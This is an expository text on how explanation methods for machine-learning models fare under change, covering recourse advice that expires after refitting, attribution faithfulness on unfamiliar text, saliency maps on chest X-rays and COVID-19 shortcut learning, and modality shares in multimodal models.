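A change in the model matters more for counterfactual explanations, because people act on them. Suppose a bank approves loans when income minus half of debt is at least 20 (all figures in thousands). An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 24 scores only 18, so the bank tells her to cut her debt to 20. She does so over a year and now scores 30 − 10 = 20, but the bank has since refitted its model and the threshold has risen to 22, so it refuses her again. The advice was faithful to the model at the time, but she now needs to cut her debt to 16.

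Researchers call this kind of advice algorithmic recourse. In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) measured how often it stops working. They trained a model on an older dataset and generated advice for everyone it rejected. They then trained a second model of the same type on a newer dataset and counted how many of those people the new model would still reject if they followed the advice exactly.

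The first number in each cell of the table is the percentage of advice that expired when the method looked for the nearest change that reverses the decision. The second is the percentage for actionable recourse, a method that uses only feature values already in the data. A dash means the method produced no advice.

| Type of model | Bail decisions, 1978 to 1980 | School pupils, Jordan to Kuwait | German Credit, original to corrected |
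|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98 / 97 | 66 / 77 | 4 / 8 |
| Random forest | 1 / 0 | 76 / – | 37 / 35 |
| Boosted trees | 0 / 0 | 57 / – | 24 / 8 |
| Support vector machine | 100 / 3 | 100 / 90 | 0 / 100 |
| Small neural network | 91 / 19 | 50 / – | – / – |
| Larger neural network | 0 / 0 | 30 / – | 0 / 0 |

The results range from 0% to 100%, and no type of model was reliable on all three datasets. Checking accuracy would not have revealed the problem on the bail data, where the second logistic regression was more accurate than the first (95.4% against 94%) yet rejected nearly everyone who had followed the advice. The second version of German Credit only corrects the coding errors that Grömping found; the borrowers and the bank are the same. The percentages for schools are the least certain, because the two samples had only 129 and 122 pupils.

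Most methods look for the smallest change that works, so their advice tends to take the applicant only just past the threshold and is especially likely to fail if the threshold later rises. Rawal and colleagues derived a formula for linear models, assuming for simplicity that the distance past the threshold follows an exponential distribution. If the average distance is m and the threshold rises by d, the share of advice that fails is 1 − e^(−d/m). When the threshold rises by 2, this gives 86% for an average distance of 1 and 39% for an average distance of 4.

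Advice can stop working even without concept drift. In tests on artificial data, Rawal and colleagues kept the rule for the outcome the same and shifted only the inputs. Much of the advice failed when the inputs shifted in one direction, but it still worked when they shifted in the other. A likely reason is that refitting the model moved its decision boundary slightly, and the advised changes ended very close to that boundary.

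Rawal and colleagues used the same training procedure for both models in each pair, so they attributed the differences between the models to the data. But refitting alone can invalidate advice. *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) cites earlier work in which advice failed after researchers changed only a neural network's starting weights or left out a single training case. Some of the advice in the table might therefore have failed even if the data had not shifted.

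### Advice that allows for a new model

A bank can make its advice last longer by asking for a larger change. If it had allowed for a threshold of 22 from the start, it would have told the applicant to cut her debt to 16 thousand. She would have had to repay 8 thousand instead of 4 thousand, but both models would have approved her.

*Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju, 2021) proposes ROAR, a method that applies this idea to all of a model's weights. ROAR looks for the change in the weights, within a set limit, that would most undermine the current advice. It then adjusts the advice to withstand that change while keeping the effort required of the applicant low, and repeats both steps until the advice stops changing.

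The table compares ROAR with the nearest-change method. "Cost" is the sum of the changes the applicant must make, with continuous features measured in standard deviations. "Survived" is the share of advice that worked on the refitted model.

| Data | Model | Nearest change: cost | Survived | ROAR: cost | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, corrected | Logistic regression | 1.02 | 54% | 3.13 | 94% |
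| German Credit, corrected | Neural network | 0.55 | 47% | 1.83 | 72% |
| Small-business loans, later years | Logistic regression | 3.57 | 31% | 3.14 | 98% |
| Small-business loans, later years | Neural network | 3.78 | 52% | 4.90 | 97% |
| Pupils, second school | Logistic regression | 8.37 | 29% | 10.88 | 67% |
| Pupils, second school | Neural network | 10.09 | 48% | 21.05 | 97% |

ROAR's advice survived more often in every row, but in most rows it required larger changes from the applicant, up to three times as large. The exception is the logistic regression for business loans, where ROAR required a slightly smaller change than the nearest-change method. The nearest-change method had evidently not found the smallest change, since actionable recourse required a change of only 1.50, though just 16% of its advice survived.

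Ordinary advice failed at very different rates in the two experiments. For logistic regression on German Credit, with the same correction and the same nearest-change method, the failure rate was 4% in Rawal and colleagues' study and 46% in Upadhyay and colleagues' study. The rate evidently depends on details of the data preparation and fitting, so a bank can't use either study to estimate its own.

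For neural networks, ROAR and actionable recourse both used LIME to approximate the model with a straight line, and this caused failures before any data had changed. On German Credit, only 78% of ROAR's advice and 16% of actionable recourse's advice worked on the original network. Because the explanations were unfaithful, applicants could have followed the advice in full and still been refused by the same network.

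ROAR also protects only against fairly small changes in the model. In tests on artificial data, less of its advice remained valid as the shift grew, although the other methods did worse. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) cites a 2025 method by Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango that gives probabilistic guarantees that advice will remain valid after the model changes. All these methods leave the extra effort to the applicant. A bank could instead accept the extra risk itself and promise to judge people by the old model for a fixed period if they follow its advice.

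### Attributions for unfamiliar text

An explanation method might also become less faithful when the inputs change but the model does not. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) tested this for text in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*. They trained the language model BERT to classify the sentiment of reviews from one source, then applied it without retraining to reviews from two other sources. They repeated this for six sources in all and compared five attribution methods with a baseline that ranked the words at random.

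One of their two measures was comprehensiveness, which is the drop in the model's confidence when the highest-ranked words are removed, divided by the drop when the whole text is blank. Suppose the model gives a review a 0.90 probability of being positive, and this falls to 0.60 without the highest-ranked words and to 0.50 when the text is blank. The score is (0.90 − 0.60)/(0.90 − 0.50) = 0.75. The researchers averaged the scores from removing between 2% and 50% of the text.

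The researchers expected the scores to fall on unfamiliar reviews, but many rose. The table shows two of the six models. DeepLift compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a blank input, and scaled attention multiplies the network's attention weights by their gradients.

| Trained on | Tested on | Random words | DeepLift | Scaled attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | IMDB | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
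| IMDB film reviews | SST film reviews | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| IMDB film reviews | Yelp reviews | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| Amazon, musical instruments | Musical instruments | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Amazon, musical instruments | Digital music | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Amazon, musical instruments | Pantry goods | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.51 |

When the IMDB model moved to SST, DeepLift's score rose from 0.25 to 0.33, but the score for random words rose more, so DeepLift's lead shrank from 0.09 to 0.06. Both scores probably rose because the model had become easier to disturb, whichever words the researchers removed. For the instruments model, DeepLift did worse than random words on both unfamiliar sources. Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore recommend trusting a method on unfamiliar data only if it beats a random ranking there.

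By this standard, faithfulness did not always fall. Scaled attention beat random words in every test. Its lead on comprehensiveness grew in six of the twelve moves to an unfamiliar source, shrank in five and stayed the same in one.

*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) repeated the set-up with REGEX, a new training method meant to make a classifier's predictions and explanations more robust. Faithfulness scores were higher on familiar than on unfamiliar reviews for every source except Yelp. REGEX raised the scores in most settings for all five attribution methods, so a team may be able to get more faithful explanations by changing how it trains the model and keeping the same explanation method.

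### Explainers built on a model's internal features

Some newer methods explain a language model through its internal activity instead of its input words. Each layer of the model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a dictionary of directions in these activations and rewrites each list as a combination of a few of these directions. Researchers then try to work out what each direction stands for, such as a topic or a nationality.

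The dictionary comes from one collection of text, and other text may produce activations that lie mostly in other directions. Suppose the activations vary in two directions, with 90% of their energy (average squared length) along the first, and the explainer has room for only that one. It loses 10% of the energy. If new text turns the main direction by 30 degrees and the explainer doesn't change, it loses 0.9 × sin²(30°) + 0.1 × cos²(30°), or 30%.

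Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) named this misalignment the "faithfulness gap" in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*. They proved that the extra energy lost lies between two fixed multiples of the square of the gap. In a small artificial network, the gap and the reconstruction error both grew as the inputs moved further from the training data.

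The GAE correction needs about 2,000 unlabelled activations from the new text. It first finds the main directions of these activations and rotates the dictionary onto them, changing it as little as possible. It then refits the dictionary by regression to reproduce the new activations more closely. Each dictionary entry still responds to the same text with the same strength, but the direction it stands for has changed. The correction took 0.5 seconds for GPT-2 Small and 2.9 seconds for Pythia-1.4B, while retraining the explainer took about 39 minutes and four hours, respectively.

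The researchers tested GAE on recent web pages, financial filings and prompts designed to make models state falsehoods. They removed the 32 most important dictionary entries and measured how far the model's score for its answer fell, since a larger fall suggests a more faithful explanation. GAE improved on the uncorrected explainer in all 12 comparisons across GPT-2 and the larger Llama-3.1-8B. On the misleading prompts, it raised one type of explainer from 0.74 to 0.96 on this measure for GPT-2, but only from 0.789 to 0.794 for Llama-3.1-8B.

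It is unclear how much the gap explains, because closing it is not enough to make an explanation faithful. In a further test by Lim and colleagues, the rotation alone reduced the gap from 7.63 to 0 but also lowered the score from 0.74 to 0.44. The regression alone raised the score to 0.85 but left a gap of 5.88. Using both gave the best score, with a gap of 1.59. A team that uses GAE would also have to recheck its labels for the dictionary entries, because an entry that once stood for a nationality may affect the model differently after the correction.

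### Using explanations to detect shift

Changes in explanations can also serve as a warning. A bank may wait years to learn which borrowers default, but it can calculate SHAP values for new applicants at once. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) used this in *Explanation Shift* to detect changes without knowing the outcomes:

1. Calculate SHAP values for held-out cases from the training period and for new cases, using the same model.
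2. Train a simple classifier to tell from the SHAP values alone whether a case is old or new.
3. Test the classifier on further cases. Its score (the area under the curve, or AUC) is the probability that it ranks a random new case as newer than a random old one. A score near 0.5 means it can't tell them apart.
4. If it can, look at its coefficients to see which features differ.

Monitoring a model's inputs directly for changes can raise false alarms. In one artificial example, researchers shifted a feature that had no bearing on the outcome. A test on the inputs detected the change, but the model's predictions and SHAP values stayed the same.

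Monitoring only a model's predictions can miss changes in its input data. Suppose a model adds two features, the first ranging from 0 to 1 and the second from 1 to 2. If they swap ranges, the distribution of predictions stays the same. But the SHAP values reveal the swap, because the first feature's average SHAP value rises from 0 to 1 and the second's falls from 0 to −1.

SHAP values can also reveal a change in how features are related. The researchers trained a model to predict the product of two uncorrelated features, then raised their correlation to 0.2. Tests on each feature separately found no difference, but tests on the SHAP values found a clear one, because each SHAP value is roughly half the product, and the average product rises from 0 to 0.2 with the correlation. The tests used 50,000 cases from each period, so they could detect small changes. The result also depends on the model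 and the kind of Shapley value. In a linear model, a feature's marginal SHAP value depends only on that feature, so testing the SHAP values one feature at a time would miss the new correlation.

To test their method on real data, Mougan and colleagues trained a model on 2014 census data from California to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes. They compared its SHAP values with those for 2018 data from California, other states and Puerto Rico. The 2018 California data were the hardest to distinguish from the original data, and the Puerto Rico data were the easiest, with citizenship status the feature that differed most. That order is plausible, but it doesn't show that the model's predictions were worse in Puerto Rico. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot predict a loss of accuracy.

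The method also cannot detect concept drift without outcomes. In the recession example, the same kinds of people apply, so the old model gives them the same predictions and SHAP values, although many more of them will default. Mougan Navarro's doctoral thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), discusses this case. Once the outcomes arrive, a team can fit a second model and compare its SHAP values with those of the first. In his test, the two features swapped roles in the formula for the outcome. The distributions of the inputs, outcomes and predictions stayed the same, and only the SHAP values differed. A team with outcomes could also measure the old model's errors, but the SHAP values help to show which relation has changed.

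Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, warns that methods designed for a fixed model and dataset can give outdated or inconsistent explanations when both keep changing. Existing quality measures apply to an explanation at a single moment, and he considers evaluation over time one of the hardest open problems in the field.

He and Stępka have used counterfactual explanations to study the drift itself. Their method groups similar people and finds one change that would reverse the decision for each group. It repeats this over time and compares the changes by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction. If the similarity falls in only one group, this suggests that the drift is local. They also track where the groups lie, which matters because cosine similarity ignores the size of a change. In the loan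 example, the required cut in debt grew from 4 to 8 thousand when the threshold rose, but the cosine similarity between the old and new advice is still 1.

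## From digit images to medical scans

Most of the examples so far used tables, in which every column has a name. In an image, a single pixel means nothing, so readers judge a saliency map by whether the highlighted region seems sensible, which is much easier with a handwritten digit than with a chest X-ray.

### Why saliency maps look right on digits

An MNIST image has 784 pixels (28 × 28), about four-fifths of them black, and the digit is the only object. Almost any saliency map that follows the strokes therefore looks right, and some methods produce such a map regardless of what the model has learned.

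Integrated Gradients, for example, compares the image with a reference image, which is often completely black. It gives pixel i the score

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · gᵢ

where xᵢ is the pixel's brightness, x′ᵢ is its brightness in the reference, and gᵢ is the average gradient (the change in the model's output per unit change in the pixel) as the reference gradually turns into the image. For a black background pixel, xᵢ and x′ᵢ are both zero, so φᵢ is zero in every model, including one that has learned nothing. All the highlights have to fall on the digit.

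The map's zero scores can be wrong. The empty gap at the top of an open 4 is good evidence that the digit isn't a 9, and ink there could change the prediction. The map gives the gap a score of zero, but few readers would notice because the highlighted strokes do look like a 4.

Other methods mostly pick out edges. Adebayo and co-authors found in 2018 that maps from a method called Guided Backpropagation hardly depend on what the model has learned, as Elangovan and Ting (2026) recount in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*. The edges in an MNIST image belong to the digit, but an X-ray also has edges from ribs, tubes and printed letters, and a viewer can't tell by eye which of them the model uses.

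### How Grad-CAM works

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a saliency method that is now common in medical imaging. It applies to convolutional networks, which pass an image through successive layers of small filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responds in each part of the image. The grids become coarser from layer to layer. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer:

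1. Run the image through the network. Record the feature maps A₁, A₂ and so on, and the score y for the class of interest, such as "pneumonia".
2. Calculate the gradient of y with respect to every cell of every feature map.
3. Average the gradients over the Z cells of each map to get one weight per map: αₖ = (1/Z) · Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).
4. Add up the weighted maps and replace negative totals with zero: L(i, j) = max(0, Σ αₖ · Aₖ(i, j)).
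5. Stretch the grid L to the size of the image and display it as colours.

Suppose two feature maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.25. In one cell their values are 4 and 2, so the weighted sum is 0.5 × 4 − 0.25 × 2 = 1.5. In another cell the values are 1 and 4, so the sum is −0.5, which Grad-CAM displays as zero. The viewer can't distinguish this cell, which counts against the diagnosis, from one that has no effect.

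The resulting map is coarse because a typical network shrinks a 224 × 224 image by a factor of 32 before the last convolutional layer, leaving a grid of 7 × 7 cells. If the original scan was 2,048 pixels wide and showed an area 35 cm wide, each cell covers about 293 pixels, or 5 cm, in each direction. A round nodule 1 cm across fills about 3% of a cell, so the map can show roughly which 5 cm square contains the nodule, but not its outline. This is hard to see in the finished picture because the software fills in smooth colours between the centres of the cells. Even the position is approximate, since each cell in the last layer depends on a much larger part of the image than the square it covers.

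A larger input gives a finer map. At 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, the same network would produce a map of 32 × 32 cells, each covering 64 pixels of the original scan, but it would need about 21 times as much computation. Earlier layers also have finer grids, but their filters respond to simpler patterns, such as edges and textures.

### Saliency maps and radiologists' outlines

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) measured how well saliency maps locate disease. They trained networks on CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, and applied seven saliency methods. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on 668 test X-rays from 500 patients, and the researchers treated these outlines as correct. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings as a human benchmark. Software turned each saliency map into an outline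 by keeping the pixels above a brightness threshold.

The researchers used two scores, intersection over union (IoU) and hit rate. IoU is the area that two outlines share, divided by the total area they cover together. Two outlines of equal size that overlap by half have an IoU of one-third. The hit rate is more lenient and measures how often the brightest point of the map falls inside the correct outline. One map of fluid around a lung had an IoU of 0.078 but still counted as a hit.

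Grad-CAM with the DenseNet121 network generally did best, but according to the preprint, its average IoU was still 26.6% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29.4% lower. The comparison left out X-rays on which the network had missed the disease, so missed diagnoses don't explain the gap.

Grad-CAM fell furthest short of the radiologists on lung lesions, where its IoU was 76.2% lower and its hit rate 65.9% lower. It also did poorly at locating support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, although the network detected them very well (an AUC of 0.969). Its IoU for these devices was 0.163, and its brightest point hit the device in only 35.7% of cases. A team that checked only the network's accuracy would have had no reason to expect these poor results.

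Maps were less accurate for small, elongated or irregular findings. When an X-ray showed the same finding in several places, Grad-CAM often highlighted one large area that covered them all. Saporta and colleagues suspect that low resolution is the cause, since their 14 × 14 maps had to cover images usually about 2,000 pixels wide. Grad-CAM's IoU was higher than the radiologists' for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), by 56.1%, and for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung). These exceptions fit the explanation, because both conditions can affect large areas with blurred borders, where a coarse map loses less detail and radiologists find it harder to agree on an outline. The radiologists' highest IoU was 0.720, for an enlarged heart.

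Some evidence has no outline. Radiologists recognise a pneumothorax, or air around the lung, partly by the absence of normal lung texture near the chest wall. A map that marks only what is present can miss this absence, just as it can miss the gap in the 4.

A low IoU does not prove that a map is unfaithful. Suppose a network detects pneumothorax by recognizing the drain that doctors insert to treat it. A faithful map would highlight the drain and score badly, while an unfaithful map that always highlighted the upper lung might score well. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the network, the saliency method or both caused the poor scores. They conclude that clinicians should not rely on the maps to validate individual decisions. I think this conclusion holds whatever the cause, because a clinician looking at a misplaced highlight can't tell what caused it.

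### Newer tests on chest X-rays

Researchers have continued to test explanations against these outlines. *MedicalPatchNet* proposes a network that works on patches of the X-ray and needs no separate explanation method. The paper uses the same two scores to compare it with EfficientNet-B0, a standard convolutional network whose predictions are explained with Grad-CAM and two related methods. The patch design could avoid some of Grad-CAM's approximations, but good scores would still measure agreement with radiologists rather than faithfulness to the network.

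Elangovan and Ting tested the stability of saliency maps instead. They trained three convolutional networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, including COVID-19 and tuberculosis. They first trained only the final part of each network, then adjusted more of its layers. They compared the saliency maps from the two stages on 2,430 images that all three networks had classified correctly both times. An IoU of 1 would mean the highlighted area had not changed.

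| Network | Final AUC | IoU with LayerCAM | IoU with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.998 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.995 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.998 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 appears most stable with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 with Grad-CAM++. The two methods differed most for InceptionV3 on COVID-19 images, where the IoU was 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++.

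Grad-CAM and LayerCAM weight feature maps differently. Suppose two of a feature map's four cells have a value of 4. The gradient is 0.9 in one of those two cells and 0.1 everywhere else. Grad-CAM multiplies both cells by the average gradient, 0.3, so each gets 1.2. LayerCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient, so they get 3.6 and 0.4. Grad-CAM++ calculates its weights differently from Grad-CAM but also applies a single weight to the whole feature map. A change that affects only some cells can therefore alter one method's picture more than another's.

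Elangovan and Ting overstate this result when they call it a complete reversal of the ranking, because ResNet50V2 came last both times. The test also doesn't separate instability from further learning. Each network's AUC had risen from about 0.97 to over 0.99 by the later stage, so a faithful map might have needed to change. But the result supports their main demand, that a claim about stable explanations should name the method. All of these networks are convolutional designs from before 2020, so the findings may not carry over to newer architectures such as vision transformers.

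### What the COVID-19 models had learned

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a system to find out what in the images it relied on. Like the earlier groups, they drew their training data from two sources. The 408 COVID-19 images came from a collection taken largely from figures in scientific papers, while the 112,120 images without COVID-19 came from a single American hospital.

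Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that such a system can "just learn to recognize datasets" without learning anything about the disease. The network did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. The loss also occurred when the researchers trained on the Spanish data and tested on the original set. Simpler models did no better, and the results did not improve when the researchers counted only the Spanish patients whose X-rays showed signs of COVID-19.

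This drop suggested a shortcut but didn't show what it was. To look for it, DeGrave and colleagues used Expected Gradients, which works like Integrated Gradients but averages over many reference images instead of using a single black one. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted laterality markers (the letters that show which side of the patient is which), arrows, image edges and the diaphragm. The markers differed in style between the two sources, and the arrows appeared only in the COVID-19 images.

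The researchers then edited the images to check what the maps suggested. They swapped the markers between two X-rays, one from a patient with COVID-19 and one from a patient without it. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the patient without it, enough to turn a probability of 0.001% into about 91%. For the patient with COVID-19, the log odds fell by 5.63, enough to turn 99% into about 26%. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. In another test, the researchers moved a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they usually appeared in the COVID-19 images, and the log odds rose by 6.57.

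They also trained a generative adversarial network, a pair of competing networks that learn to produce realistic images, to make X-rays without COVID-19 look like X-rays with it. The network changed the opacity of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added markers and altered the image borders. It can reveal differences that a saliency map misses because they affect brightness over a wide area.

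DeGrave and colleagues conclude that developers should use explanations before any clinical deployment, but their investigation relied on much more than saliency maps. They suspected a problem because of how earlier groups had assembled the data, and a test on the Spanish X-rays confirmed it. They used the maps to find possible shortcuts and the edits to show that the model relied on them. An outside test alone would not have been enough, because some shortcuts also work at other hospitals. For example, a network can recognise a patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam in new data, and may appear to detect COVID-19 if these are related to the disease there too.

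### Shortcuts that nobody has suspected

An engineer usually doesn't know which shortcut a model might have learned. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations can reveal a shortcut to somebody who isn't looking for it. They planted hospital tags, striped patterns and blurred backgrounds as shortcuts in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In the hand data, for example, they added the tag to the X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They counted a model as relying on a shortcut if adding it to other images switched at least 85% of the predictions to the associated class. For their comparison models, the figure was below 10%.

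The table shows how closely the saliency maps of tagged images resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A score of 1 means the two are identical. The first number in each cell is for a model that uses the tag, and the second is for a model that ignores it.

| Method | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
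| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model used it, but many also highlighted it when the model didn't. With the plain gradient method on dogs, the model that ignored the tag scored higher than the one that used it. An engineer who saw these maps could reject a sound model. Guided Backpropagation had the highest scores in both the first position and the second, as expected of a method that responds to edges.

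When the engineer sees only images without the tag, the maps can't highlight it. For hands, three of the methods produced different maps for the shortcut model and the normal model, with a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the researchers' rule of thumb. But an engineer who has only one of the models can't compare the maps, and nothing in that model's map would suggest a tag. The blurred background was even harder to detect, and every method did poorly at revealing it even when the image contained it.

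Adebayo and colleagues also tested two other types of explanation. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept, such as stripes, that the user defines with example images, so it can't find a concept that nobody thinks to define. It detected the tag and the stripes, with fewer false alarms than saliency maps, but not the blur. Influence functions list the training images that most affected a prediction, and they helped only when the user chose a test image containing the shortcut.

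The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
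|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective without a warning, because only warned participants using TCAV rejected the shortcut model. This standard is strict, since SmoothGrad and TCAV did raise some doubt without a warning. Both lowered the shortcut model's median rating from 4 to 3 and left the normal model's at 4. But a median of 3 would not stop a hospital from deploying a faulty model.

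*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some post hoc explanations may be effective against unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on this task. But even if an explanation contains enough information to distinguish faulty models from sound ones, a person looking at a single model still has to recognise the fault.

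### The necktie and other visible shortcuts

The DetoxAI project, which Stefanowski describes, had more success with saliency maps. It examined networks trained on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. Wearing a necktie is strongly associated with gender in these photographs, so a network can use the tie as a substitute for gender. The networks consistently misclassified people wearing ties as not smiling, and the saliency maps highlighted the ties. The researchers tried several saliency methods before choosing concept relevance propagation, which traces a prediction backwards through the layers and also identifies the neurons most closely linked to a concept.

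The team then applied methods for removing a concept from a trained network without retraining it from scratch. With most of these methods, the maps focused less on ties and measures of fairness between groups improved. The fairness measures matter because they come from the network's predictions. A change in the maps alone could mean that the correction had changed the explanation more than the decisions.

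The necktie was easy to spot with a saliency map because it occupies one place in the picture and anybody can see that it has nothing to do with smiling. CelebA also labels each photograph for neckties, gender and smiling, so the researchers could count the errors among people wearing ties. The snow behind the wolves and the markers on the COVID-19 X-rays were just as visible, and viewers knew enough to recognise both as irrelevant.

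A saliency map shows where a model is sensitive but not what it responds to there, so a shortcut is much harder to see when it isn't confined to one part of the image. If a network uses the sharpness of an X-ray to identify the hospital, its map may highlight the lungs because they contain plenty of fine detail, and a radiologist would be reassured that the network was looking in the right place.

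The choice of which images to explain also matters. Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone checking for a visible shortcut to use images that contain it and to explain the model's output for the class associated with it. Random inspection can easily miss these images. Only 0.36% of the COVID-19 training images were positive, so a random sample of 20 would have about a 7% chance of including even one, and an engineer could look through all 20 maps without seeing any of the arrows.

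Shortcuts that affect the whole image need a different kind of test. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses "detectives", networks that researchers have checked can detect one particular shortcut, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate the positive from the negative X-rays in a dataset, the shortcut is present and a diagnostic model could learn it. The test found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. A team can run the test without a saliency map and before training a diagnostic model, but still has to decide which shortcuts to test for.

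## Inputs that combine images, text and tables

The X-ray models in the last section received only an image, but newer models can also take the referral letter and the blood results. To explain such a model with LIME or SHAP, someone has to decide what counts as one feature in the image, the text and the table, and then compare contributions across all three.

### What counts as one feature

A laboratory value is a single named number, so it is naturally one feature. But an analyst can divide a clinical letter into sentences, words or tokens (the word pieces that a language model processes), and an image into regions, patches or pixels. There is no rule for how many patches correspond to one haemoglobin result, yet the choice of units can determine which modality appears to matter most.

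For the same model and patient, an X-ray's total Shapley value can depend on how many features the analyst divides it into. Suppose a model's score is 1 when it has the whole X-ray and one sentence from the referral letter, and 0 when any part of either is missing. If the X-ray counts as one feature, it and the sentence each get a Shapley value of 0.5. If the analyst cuts the X-ray into four patches, each patch and the sentence get 0.2, so the X-ray's total rises to 0.8. With 16 patches, it rises to 0.94.

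Adding up absolute values can have a similar effect even without interactions. Suppose an X-ray and a sentence each raise a prediction by 0.10, so each has half of the total. If the X-ray is split into four patches, their values might be 0.20, −0.15, 0.10 and −0.05. These still add up to 0.10, but their absolute values add up to 0.50, so the X-ray's share rises to 83%.

Averaging the values within each modality removes the advantage of having more pieces, but it can reverse the result. In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, Pollard and Wray (2025) estimated Shapley values for models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos, counting each frame and each word as a feature. The table shows their results for VideoLLaMA3 on 50 questions from the EgoSchema dataset. The last column shows how far the model's accuracy fell from 70% when they blanked out each part of the input.

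| Part of the input | Share, values summed | Share, values averaged | Accuracy lost without it (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video, up to 180 frames | 30% | 14% | 26 |
| Question | 14% | 40% | 6 |
| Answer options | 56% | 46% | 48 |

Summing and averaging the same Shapley values give different results. The video matters about twice as much as the question by one calculation and about a third as much by the other. The sums agree better with the loss of accuracy here, but a loss of 6 points is only three questions. The averages also depend on the frame rate, because doubling it adds near-identical frames that split the credit, which cuts the average per frame by about half.

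A method in *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) treats the whole image as one feature and the whole text as another, which avoids counting pieces. It masks the image, the text and then both, and measures how far the log probability of the model's answer falls each time. If the falls are 1, 2 and 4, the Shapley values are 1.5 for the image and 2.5 for the text, so the image's share is 37.5%. The method then multiplies every image token's score by the same factor to match that share, which leaves the ranking of tokens within the image unchanged.

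Calculating each modality's share still requires deciding what counts as a modality. Pollard and Wray treat the question and the answer options as two modalities, although both are text. If a model needs all its inputs, the image's share is one half when the text counts as one modality and one third when it counts as two.

### How much models rely on text

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, proposed a widely used measure of modality shares. They calculate a Shapley value φⱼ for each text token and image patch and then add up the absolute values:

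text share = Σ |φⱼ| over text tokens / Σ |φⱼ| over all tokens and patches

The image accounts for the rest. They ignore whether a contribution is positive or negative, because a patch that lowers the score also shows that the model is using the image. To keep the comparison fair, they cut the image into about as many patches as the text has tokens, usually 16.

Earlier researchers measured how much accuracy falls when a modality is missing. That approach fails when the model was already wrong, since a model can rely heavily on an image and still give the wrong answer. MM-SHAP measures each modality's contribution without using accuracy. One of its tests used captions with a deliberate error, such as a wrong number of objects. When the wrong captions contained small numbers, which are common in training data, the accuracy of the model LXMERT fell from 69.2% to 42.6%, but the share of its prediction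 that MM-SHAP attributed to text barely changed (47.3% and 46.4%).

MM-SHAP showed that models differ in which input they rely on more, although some earlier work had suggested that all such models favour the same one. Across all the caption tests, the average text share was 50.7% for CLIP, 41.9% for LXMERT and between 56% and 62% for four versions of ALBEF. In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) tested four later models that write their answers word by word, each with seven billion parameters. On questions about photographs, these models had much higher text shares, from 85% to 97%.

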